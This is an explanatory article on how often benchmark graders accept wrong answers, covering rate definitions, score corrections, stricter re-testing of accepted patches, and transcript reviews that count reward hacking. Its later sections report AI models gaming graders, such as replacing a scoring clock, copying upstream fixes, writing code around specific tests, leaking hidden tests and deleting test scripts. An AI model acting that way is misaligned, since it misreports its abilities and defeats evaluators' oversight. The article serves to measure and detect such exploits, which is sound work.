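# Measuring how often automatic graders accept wrong answers

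## What a false accept is and which rates describe it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the answers. A model may submit thousands of answers to one benchmark, so a grader (called a verifier in many papers), which is a program or a second model, marks each one right or wrong. Each submitted answer is called a completion, and it can be a text, a program, a patch to existing code or the final state of a computer. A false accept happens when the grader marks a completion right even though it does not do what the task requires.

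False accepts inflate published scores, and when the grader's verdict is used as a training signal, they reward a model for wrong answers. Researchers divide the same false accepts by different totals but give the results similar names, usually "false-positive rate". Two papers can therefore correctly report rates of 25% and 2% for the same grader.

### What graders do

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives the model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code it concerns. The model writes a patch, and the grader applies it and runs unit tests. These are short programs that call the code and compare the result with an expected value. The grader counts the patch as correct if the tests pass.

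A maths answer checker examines only the final answer. It extracts that answer from the text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key, so that "0.5" ideally matches a key of "1/2". A model judge is a language model told to read the response, often beside a reference answer, and return a verdict. Judges have odd weaknesses. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite cases in which a judge approved a response consisting of a single colon.

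The same graders are also used in training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces several completions for one task, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the completions that score above their group's average more likely. It treats a wrong answer that the grader accepted the same as a correct one.

### The four outcomes

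In a hypothetical benchmark, a model submits 5 completions for each of 40 tasks. Of the 200 completions, 80 are correct and 120 are wrong. The grader accepts 76 of the correct completions and 30 of the wrong ones, and those 30 come from 8 tasks.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76 | 4 (false rejects) | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 (false accepts) | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 200 |

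A published score uses only the bottom row: 106 of 200, or 53%. The truth is 80 of 200, or 40%.

To fill in the two upper rows, someone needs a second, more reliable check of the answers. This reference check may be a longer test suite, a human reader or a stronger judge, and it needs a settled idea of what the task asks. When NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on evaluations, it goes by what the evaluator intended the task to require, not by whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something unwanted.

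That standard settles some cases that the written task leaves open. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, a 2026 study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports an example from a task that asked for a fluid-dynamics program. The grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that had no grid and solved no equations. The program evaluated the exact solutions printed in the specification and hard-coded one diagnostic value to zero, which met every requirement the grader tested.

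In other cases, whether an accept is false depends on what the task requires. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran the open-source checker math-verify on ten completions that mentioned the right number in prose without marking it as the final answer, and the checker accepted all of them. These are false accepts under Ray's stricter rule, but a more lenient grader might count them as correct. Gupta and Joshi raise a similar point about a correct answer reached through faulty steps, which should be rejected only if the task was meant to reward valid reasoning.

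### Five rates from the same completions

| Rate | What it divides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | false accepts by all wrong completions | 30/120 = 25% |
| Wrong share of accepts | false accepts by all accepted completions | 30/106 = 28% |
| False accepts among all completions | false accepts by everything graded | 30/200 = 15% |
| Hackable-task share | tasks with at least one false accept by all tasks | 8/40 = 20% |
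| Attack success rate | accepted attacks by all attacks | needs an attacker |

The false-accept rate answers the question "if a completion is wrong, how likely is the grader to pass it?" Ray defines the false-positive rate this way, and Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, who study the checkers that tell a software agent its work is finished, use the term "false-accept rate" itself. (With no wrong completions in the set, the rate has no value.)

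Dividing by all completions gives a smaller number whenever some completions are correct. One of Ray's experiments has the same make-up as the example, with 120 wrong completions and 80 correct ones. A deliberately buggy maths checker accepted 83.2% of the wrong ones, and those false accepts, about 100 of them, were 49.8% of all completions. In Ray's set of 500 tool calls, every completion was wrong, so both rates were 86.9%.

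The wrong share of accepts is the fraction of accepted completions that are wrong. It is the natural figure for anyone who goes back over accepted work, since refused completions need no second look. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models repair a bug or rewrite the program, took 216 patches that had passed its unit tests and submitted them to the official judge of the programming site LeetCode. Four failed, which the paper reports as "a false-positive rate of 1.85%". This figure is a wrong share of accepts because all 216 patches had already passed the unit tests. It does not take into account how many wrong patches those tests had caught.

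The difference matters because the wrong share of accepts changes with the model even when the grader doesn't change. The grader in the example passes 25% of wrong completions and 95% of correct ones. If a model gets 10% of its completions right, 70% of the accepts are wrong. If it gets 93% right, 2% are. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that weaker models have a higher "false positive rate" on two sets of short Python exercises, but it measures the share of passing programs that failed a longer test suite. Some of that trend would appear even if the original tests passed the same fraction of every model's errors. The paper's practical conclusion still holds, because someone who resamples a weak model until the tests pass is affected by the share of accepts that are wrong and has little use for the false-accept rate.

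The hackable-task share counts tasks, so it reflects how concentrated the false accepts are, which the other rates do not. In the example, the 30 false accepts come from 8 tasks, so repairing those 8 test suites would remove them all. With 5 completions per task, the same 30 could have come from as few as 6 tasks or as many as 30, and the false-accept rate would still have been 25%. The hackable-task share also depends on how many completions each task receives. A single false accept marks a task as hackable permanently, so adding completions can raise the share but never lower it.

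Suppose a tester writes two completions for each of the 40 tasks, 80 in all, trying only to get them past the grader and not to do the tasks. If the grader accepts 36 of them, the attack success rate is 45%.

Audits often report several of these rates at once. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a model assigned to attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks produced 127 patches. Of these, 25 passed the tests (20% of the attempts), on 14 tasks (29% of the tasks). Rajan then compared the passing patches with each task's reference fix, both by text and by running them on the same inputs. Seven were the reference fix or behaved just like it, so the attacker had solved those tasks by accident. The remaining 18 patches make up 14% of the attempts and cover 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the tasks. All four percentages come from one run of one attacker.

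### From the reported score back to the true one

Write p for the true share of correct completions, FAR for the false-accept rate and FRR for the false-reject rate, which in the example is 4/80, or 5%. Accepted completions come from two places. A fraction p of the completions is correct, and the grader passes 1 − FRR of those. The other 1 − p is wrong, and the grader passes FAR of those. So

$$\text{score} = p\,(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FAR}$$

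and with the example's numbers 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.38 + 0.15 = 0.53.

Collecting the terms in p gives score = FAR + (1 − FRR − FAR)p, which is a straight line. In the example, a model that gets nothing right scores 25%. Statisticians call the slope Youden's J. Here it is 0.70, so a real gain of ten points shows up as seven. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the score is too high when p is below FAR/(FAR + FRR) and too low when p is above it. In the example this threshold is 83%, so the grader overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 83% of the time.

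The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi list a rule-based checker with a false-reject rate of 10.4% and no false accepts, and a model judge with a false-reject rate of 16.2% and a false-accept rate of 33.6%. A model that answers 40% of the problems correctly would score about 36% with the checker and 54% with the judge.

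Since the relation is a line, anyone who knows both error rates can run it backwards:

$$p = \frac{\text{score} - \text{FAR}}{1-\text{FRR}-\text{FAR}} = \frac{0.53-0.25}{0.70} = 0.40$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. In their terms, 1 − FRR is the sensitivity and 1 − FAR is the specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model judge that decides whether two peer reviewers made the same criticism, with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. With those figures, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but barely changes a raw rate of 20%.

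The correction requires a grader that accepts correct completions more often than wrong ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as a true-positive rate above the false-positive rate. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the score carries no information about p. If they are close, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the corrected result.

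Having too few labels causes the same problem. Suppose the reference check in the example had covered only 3 wrong completions, and the grader had by chance accepted 2 of them, which happens about one time in seven. The estimated FAR would then be 67%, and the corrected accuracy would be −48%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations, had only 3 labelled items from outside the catalogue for its film data, and three of the four corrected values for that data were negative.

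The error rates must also be in the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looks for defects in conversations with a transaction agent. It warns that the judge's measured recall counts defect patterns while the score counts single turns, so the corrected value is good only to an order of magnitude. For the same reason, a hackable-task share can't replace the false-accept rate in the formula. In one batch, that judge flagged nothing although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects, and reweighting can't recover those defects because there are no flags to reweight.

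Reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers to correct its verdicts on another's saves expensive labelling, but it can produce a confident wrong result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. Raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for Gemma then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

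### Ordinary mistakes and exploits

Fiedler's result is evidence against treating the false-accept rate as a fixed property of a grader. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that "a rate belongs to a specific gate" (their word for the checker), but the rate depends just as much on which wrong answers the checker is given.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-accept rates were 32% and 83%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error, since weak models contradict themselves within a solution, whereas strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

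This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found the problem worse for weak models. The graders differ, with unit tests in one case and judges in the other, but the difference between counting errors as a share of wrong answers and as a share of accepted answers could alone explain the discrepancy. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and has a false-accept rate of 32%, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and has a false-accept rate of 83%. With 5% false rejects for both, 75% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with only 9% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes few errors even though the judge misses most of them. The false-accept rate can also change within a single training run, because the model being trained keeps changing its answers. For this reason, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that its accuracy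 figures describe each judge on the outputs of the model it was training, not on a common set.

Most of the wrong completions so far have been ordinary mistakes, where a model tried the task and failed, and the grader missed it. An exploit, by contrast, is a completion that earns credit through a flaw in the grading. One patch in Rajan's audit checks which functions led to it being called, and changes its behaviour only when one of two particular test functions is among them. The fluid-dynamics program without a grid is also an exploit, although its specification more or less supplied the answers.

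For exploits, the rate depends on the attacker, the information it has and the number of attempts it gets. Rajan found that 22.4% of tasks were hackable with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt, tests and 49 tasks, the share rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs, and 35 tasks (71%) were hacked in at least one run. When Rajan removed the excerpt of the reference fix that the attacker had been shown, the average dropped to 32.0%. A hackable-task share or an attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless without identifying the attacker, its information and its number of attempts. An exploit suite, a fixed collection of known exploits, holds the attacker constant and so makes graders comparable, though only on those exploits.

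An attack success rate also doesn't measure how far off a benchmark score is, because that depends on how often the model under test attacks. In the example, the score stays at 53% if the model never attacks. If all 120 of its wrong completions were attacks with the tester's 45% success rate, the grader would accept 54 of them and the score would be 65%. Correcting that score with the old false-accept rate of 25% would give 57%, although the model still gets 40% right.

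## Re-testing accepted programs with stronger tests, 2022 to 2026

The first researchers to measure false accepts studied ordinary mistakes, not exploits. They collected programs that had passed a benchmark's tests and counted how many failed a stricter check. The count depends heavily on which stricter check is used. On one set of 11,041 accepted patches, one tool's extra tests rejected 1% and another's rejected 20%.

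### Short programs

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, wrote programs for problems from the competition website Codeforces. It could sample a million programs for a single problem, and with that many attempts some wrong programs will pass weak tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) read accepted programs by hand to find out how many were wrong. For each dataset, they randomly chose 50 problems that a small version of the model had solved and examined one accepted program per problem.

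| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, added tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

APPS and HumanEval are older sets of programming problems, and HumanEval has 164 short Python exercises. Li and colleagues, the AlphaCode team, built CodeContests themselves, largely from Codeforces. That site doesn't display test cases longer than about 400 characters, so the copied test suites had gaps. They filled the gaps by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers, and swapping characters in the existing inputs. Each new input also needed an expected output, so they ran 30 correct solutions on it and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same answer.

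Li and colleagues call their figures false-positive rates, but the figures are the share of accepted programs that were wrong, since nobody examined the rejected programs. The fall from 62% to 4% also overstates the effect of the new tests, because the team dropped problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all expected the same output, which a program that always prints "YES" could pass. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. When Li and colleagues also counted programs that gave the right output but exceeded the contest problems' time or memory limits, the share for the improved dataset was 46%.

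Reading programs by hand is too slow for comparing many models. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) automated the check with a tool named EvalPlus. It shows ChatGPT the reference solution of a HumanEval exercise and collects about 30 difficult inputs. A mutation program then generates roughly 1,000 more by changing each value in a way that suits its type, such as adding or subtracting one from a number, or removing or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on the same inputs, and the program fails if the outputs differ. This raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764.1.

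One program that the new tests caught was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The order happened to come out right on the original inputs.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost every score fell. GPT-4 went from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. GPT-4 wrote one program per exercise, so its scores correspond to 145 and 125 of the 164 exercises. The extra tests therefore rejected 20 of the 145 programs accepted earlier, or 14%. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests but beat it on the new ones.

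The 14% is less than half the rate that Li and colleagues found for AlphaCode on the same exercises. AlphaCode was a much weaker model, and they sampled its programs differently. They took one accepted program from each exercise that the model had solved at least once in 200 tries, so an exercise with a single lucky pass counted as much as one that the model solved every time.

A small set of tests can still catch many wrong programs if the tests are chosen well. Liu and colleagues cut their tests from 764 per exercise to about 16, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. When they chose tests to execute every branch of the reference solution that the full set reached, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original result. When they instead chose tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, it scored 78.7%, which means those tests caught far more of its wrong programs than the tests chosen for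 code coverage.

This design counts a program as wrong when its output differs from the reference solution's, but Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December because of a missing bracket. They rewrote the reference solutions and added explicit input conditions to 83 exercises, so that programs would not fail on inputs the task never allowed.

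However, a program can fail a stronger test without being wrong. The EvalPlus project later extended MBPP, another set of short Python problems, from 3.1 to 105.4 tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on the original tests and collected 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all of them under written rules and could verify 47.57% as wrong. For two other model families, the figures were 45% and 63%. Counting every failure on the extra tests as a false accept may therefore give up to about twice the true number.

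### Patches to real projects

A patch to a large project is harder to check than a short exercise, because it can fix the reported bug and break code elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran all the other existing test files. After excluding unreliable tests and complaints about code style, they found that 68 of 877 accepted patches (7.8%) from three coding agents failed tests that the reference fix passed.

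They then built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behaviour between an accepted patch and the reference fix. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and selects up to ten. For each function, it gives the model GPT-4o mini both patches and requests a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To exclude tests with random results, PatchDiff runs each candidate 20 times per patch and keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

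PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56 of them, while two ordinary test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none.

A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be correct, so people made the final decision. One researcher compared 77 of the 260 patches with the bug reports and discussed doubtful cases with a second. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and left 51 undecided. Half of the wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something unrelated.

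One of these concerned SymPy, a mathematics library that, under a certain setting, raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The accepted patch switched the check off under that setting, which removed the false error but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary. PatchDiff's test creates a point with such a coordinate and checks that SymPy raises an error.

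Wang and colleagues extrapolate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong, enough to raise the agents' scores by about 6 points. This estimate is uncertain because 51 patches remain undecided. If all of them were wrong, about 28% of accepted patches would be wrong.

Two other projects left the decision mostly to generated tests. UTBoost, a 2025 tool, adds tests to the existing suites. *SWE-ABS* (2026) also adds tests, but uses deliberately broken fixes to find missing ones. First, GPT-5 writes tests for code that the reference fix affects and that no existing test runs. Then it writes up to two altered versions of the fix, and a model judge decides whether each behaves differently from the reference fix. If a broken version passes, GPT-5 must add a test that the reference fix passes and the broken version fails. If an equivalent version fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests.

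In one task, the astronomy library Astropy had to read a file format in which "NO", in any capitalization, marks a missing value. A broken version handled "NO" and "no" but failed on "No", which the existing tests didn't cover. When broken versions like this one guided the new tests, those tests caught at least one accepted patch on 251 tasks, compared with 198 without that guidance.

SWE-ABS applied the new tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8% (the abstract gives 19.71%). The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests had rejected 105 of the same patches. A harder benchmark does not guarantee better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is more difficult and covers four programming languages, the new tests lowered scores by an average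 of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that refuse correct work

Nobody examined all 2,184 refusals individually, so the accuracy of the 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being correct. The SWE-ABS team inspected those tests and found 53 tasks whose tests required details specific to the reference fix. For example, the reference fix for a bug in the testing tool pytest shortened a displayed value to 42 characters. The bug report didn't mention a limit, but patches with longer output failed the new test. The team corrected such tests before counting refusals. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 refusals, or 15% of the accepted patches.

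*SWE-ABS* describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests refuse. *SWE-ABS* also sorted 100 refused patches by type of error (47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes), but it had no category for correct patches, so this doesn't show how many the tests refuse either. The 19.8% is best read as the share that failed stricter tests, and the share that was actually wrong is probably somewhat lower.

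Benchmarks' original tests can have the same defect. One test in SWE-bench Verified compares an error message in Astropy word for word with the developers' own text, so a patch that corrects the message in different words fails. OpenAI had paid 93 developers to remove tasks with overly specific tests when it created SWE-bench Verified, but some evidently remained. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models had solved them inconsistently over repeated runs. Each task received at least six reviews by experienced engineers, who found tests tied to one implementation and tests for requirements missing from the bug report. Rajan gives the share of tasks with flawed tests as 59.4%.

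Rajan lists this figure beside the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that are hackable and says that the measurements "point the same direction". Both indicate that the benchmark is unreliable. But the flaws that OpenAI's reviewers described make graders reject correct work, which lowers scores, while hackable tasks let wrong work pass, which raises them. How common one flaw is therefore isn't evidence of how common the other is.

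The 59.4% also applies only to tasks selected because models had trouble with them, and tests that reject correct patches are likely to be concentrated in such tasks. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark if none of the other 362 had flawed tests. An estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes.

### From the wrong share to the false-accept rate

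To turn the wrong share of accepts into a false-accept rate, one also needs to know how many wrong programs the grader refused, and hardly anyone checks those. Let a be the fraction of completions that the grader accepts, w the wrong share among accepted completions and r the wrong share among refused ones. Of all completions, a fraction aw is wrong and accepted, and a fraction (1 − a)r is wrong and refused. The false-accept rate is the first as a share of both together:

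$$\text{FAR} = \frac{aw}{aw + (1-a)\,r}$$

In the example with 40 tasks, a = 106/200 = 0.53, w = 30/106 = 0.283 and r = 90/94 = 0.957. The formula gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 25%, as before.

Someone who re-tests only the accepted completions doesn't know r, and usually assumes that every refusal was right, which means r = 1. In the example, this assumption gives a false-accept rate of 24%, a small error. Any correct completions among the refusals would lower r and raise the false-accept rate, so the assumption gives a lower limit on that rate as long as w is accurate.

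Applied to published scores, the formula changes the picture considerably:

| Model and benchmark | Accepted | Refused | Accepted, then failed stronger tests | Wrong share of accepts | False-accept rate if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 145 | 19 | 20 | 14% | 51% |
| CodeGen 2B, HumanEval | 40 | 124 | 6 | 15% | 5% |
| 30 agents, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 3,959 | 2,184 | 20% | 36% |

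Liu and colleagues also tested CodeGen 2B, a small open model. Its accepted programs were wrong about as often as GPT-4's, but the original HumanEval tests missed 5% of its errors and half of GPT-4's. The counts are small, but the difference is tenfold. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when models acted as judges.

For the 30 agents, one in five accepted patches was wrong, and more than a third of wrong patches were accepted. The second figure is the false-accept rate. It would be 41% if only 80% of the patches refused by the original tests were really wrong, which OpenAI's audit makes conceivable. The rate would be lower if any of the 2,184 accepted patches that the SWE-ABS tests later refused were correct.

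### Why more attempts do not help beyond a point

With a perfect grader, a weak model could make up for its errors by trying again until an answer passed. Stroebl and colleagues showed that false accepts limit how accurate this method can be, no matter how much extra computing is used.

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and every correct one. On each try there is a 10% chance of a correct accepted answer and a 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance of a wrong accepted one. The search stops at the first acceptance, whichever kind it is. The probability that the accepted answer is right is therefore

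$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.045} \approx 69\%$$

on the first try, the tenth or the thousandth. More tries only make it more likely that something passes. After one try the user has a correct accepted answer on 10% of tasks, after ten tries on 55% and after thirty on 68%. The figure never exceeds 69%. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the grader would have to let through fewer than 0.6% of the wrong ones, a far lower rate than any in the table above.

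This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but tasks in real benchmarks vary in difficulty. Suppose instead that the model is right 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so its average is still 10%. With one try per task, 69% of accepted answers are right, as before. With unlimited tries, every task eventually gets an accepted answer, which is right for 83% of the easier tasks and none of the others, or 42% overall. In this case, extra attempts lower the share of accepted answers that are right, because the easier tasks finish early and most of the later acceptances come from tasks that the model can't do.

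AlphaCode generated a million programs per problem on CodeContests, an extreme case of this kind of search, but only 200 on HumanEval. Li and colleagues note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so part of the gap between 62% and 30% in their hand check probably comes from the number of attempts rather than the tests.

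## Counting exploits in models' own test runs, 2025 to 2026

Stronger tests still examine only the finished program, so they miss exploits that leave nothing wrong in it. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes a SWE-bench Verified run in which OpenAI's model o3 downloaded the latest version of the function it was supposed to repair. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models.) A fix copied from the project's own developers would pass any test suite. Accepting it isn't strictly a false accept, because the code does what the task asks, but the result doesn't show whether the model could have found the fix itself. To catch this kind of exploit, someone has to read the transcript, the log of the model's messages and commands.

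### Reading the transcripts

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* that o3 had exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. One exploit replaced the clock function that the scoring program relied on. METR later counted 18 exploits in 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3%, according to *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The GPT-5 figure pools RE-Bench with HCAST, another METR task set, so the two percentages don't show how much less GPT-5 cheated than o3.

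CAISI searched its old evaluation logs in the same way, with models doing most of the reading. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure. Three different models review each transcript, along with its score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each reviewer names the kind of cheating, points to the messages that show it, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. A separate flag marks cases where the cheating produced the accepted solution. CAISI kept detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating. NIST notes that the reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution to compare with.

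| Benchmark | How models cheated | Cases found | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | found the answer online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | looked up newer code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | disabled checks or wrote code for the specific tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | caused the required effect without the intended attack | five models | 4.8% |

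In CVE-Bench, a model must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. The grader checks only for the effect, such as the server no longer responding. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server failed, and the grader counted that as a success. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks.

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the review for CAISI, call the percentages lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. The percentages also combine results from models that behave differently. Five models each attempted the SWE-bench tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. All five cases of code written around the tests came from o4-mini, which did this in 1% of its runs.

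On this benchmark, ordinary mistakes seem to have been a much bigger problem than exploits. About 15% of the leaderboard agents' submissions passed the original tests but failed the tests in *SWE-ABS*, while CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs. The agents were different and neither count is exact, but the first rate is about fifty times the second, so both could be well off without changing the conclusion.

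### Attempts and acceptances

CAISI's reviewers found many more attempts to cheat than successes. All 14 models in the Cybench logs tried at least once to guess the flag, the secret string that proves a challenge is solved, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files in some runs. The scoring system restores the original files before running the tests, so the edits had no effect.

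A count of accepted exploits therefore mixes the model's behaviour with the grader's weakness. If a is the chance that the model tries an exploit in a given run, and s is the chance that the grader accepts an exploit once the model has tried it, then

$$\text{accepted exploits per run} = a \times s$$

Suppose a grader accepts every exploit (s = 1). A model that never tries one (a = 0) completes 200 runs on it, and the reviewers count zero exploits. A second model tries an exploit in 10% of its 200 runs, and the same grader accepts all 20. A third model tries one in 30% of its runs, but on a different grader that rejects every exploit, so the count is again zero. The first and third counts are the same, although one grader accepts every exploit and the other accepts none.

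More runs by the honest model wouldn't help measure s, the attack success rate, because a zero count only puts an upper bound on the product of a and s. Measuring s requires attempts, so some auditors instruct a model to cheat.

The product is still useful for checking a published score, because it is the share of runs in which this model got credit through an exploit on this benchmark. It also reveals an unfair comparison, because the second model can score higher than the first just by cheating, even if the two are equally capable. NIST makes the same point about models that follow the intent of their instructions.

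If reviewers catch only a share d of the accepted exploits, the reported rate is a × s × d, so a low rate could come from a low value of any of the three factors.

### One set of runs, three results

After reviewers find exploits, evaluators must decide how to score them. METR (2026) had to make this decision for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one task, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

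METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
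| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. This is partly because the task set has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so how a handful of runs are judged can change the estimate greatly. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

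Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting the run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is too harsh if it took a shortcut it didn't need. Counting the run as a success assumes the model could have solved it. Leaving the run out assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. None of these treatments corrects for unnoticed exploits, which remain in the data as successes.

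METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also notes that a model's instructions can change how often it cheats. The value of *a* in the formula therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt.

### Comparing ways to detect exploits

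Since these counts depend on how exploits are detected, Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie to compare three detection methods. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent works in a folder containing the problem statement, some test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it can edit. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem.

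The first method flags a program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one. The second flags any change to the test files. The third has a model judge read the problem and the final program. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

On 145 clearly specified problems, Codex (running GPT-5) had one confirmed exploit, Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) had three and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) had one. The other nine problems had faulty tests or tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. On those nine, Codex had four, Claude Code had three and Gemini CLI had two, which put the rates between 22% and 44%, compared with 2% or less on the clearly specified problems.

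The definition of an exploit affected the measured rate as much as the tests did. Claude Code also submitted shortcuts on 20.7% of the clear problems, such as programs that solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues put these in a separate category because they might be honest best efforts. Counting them as exploits raises Claude Code's rate on the clear problems from about 2% to 23%.

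The held-out tests flagged 14 programs across all the problems. Seven were exploits, three were shortcuts of this kind, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones. The check for edited files did worse, because it flagged only correct programs. Only Gemini triggered it, mostly by deleting the test script after its program had passed.

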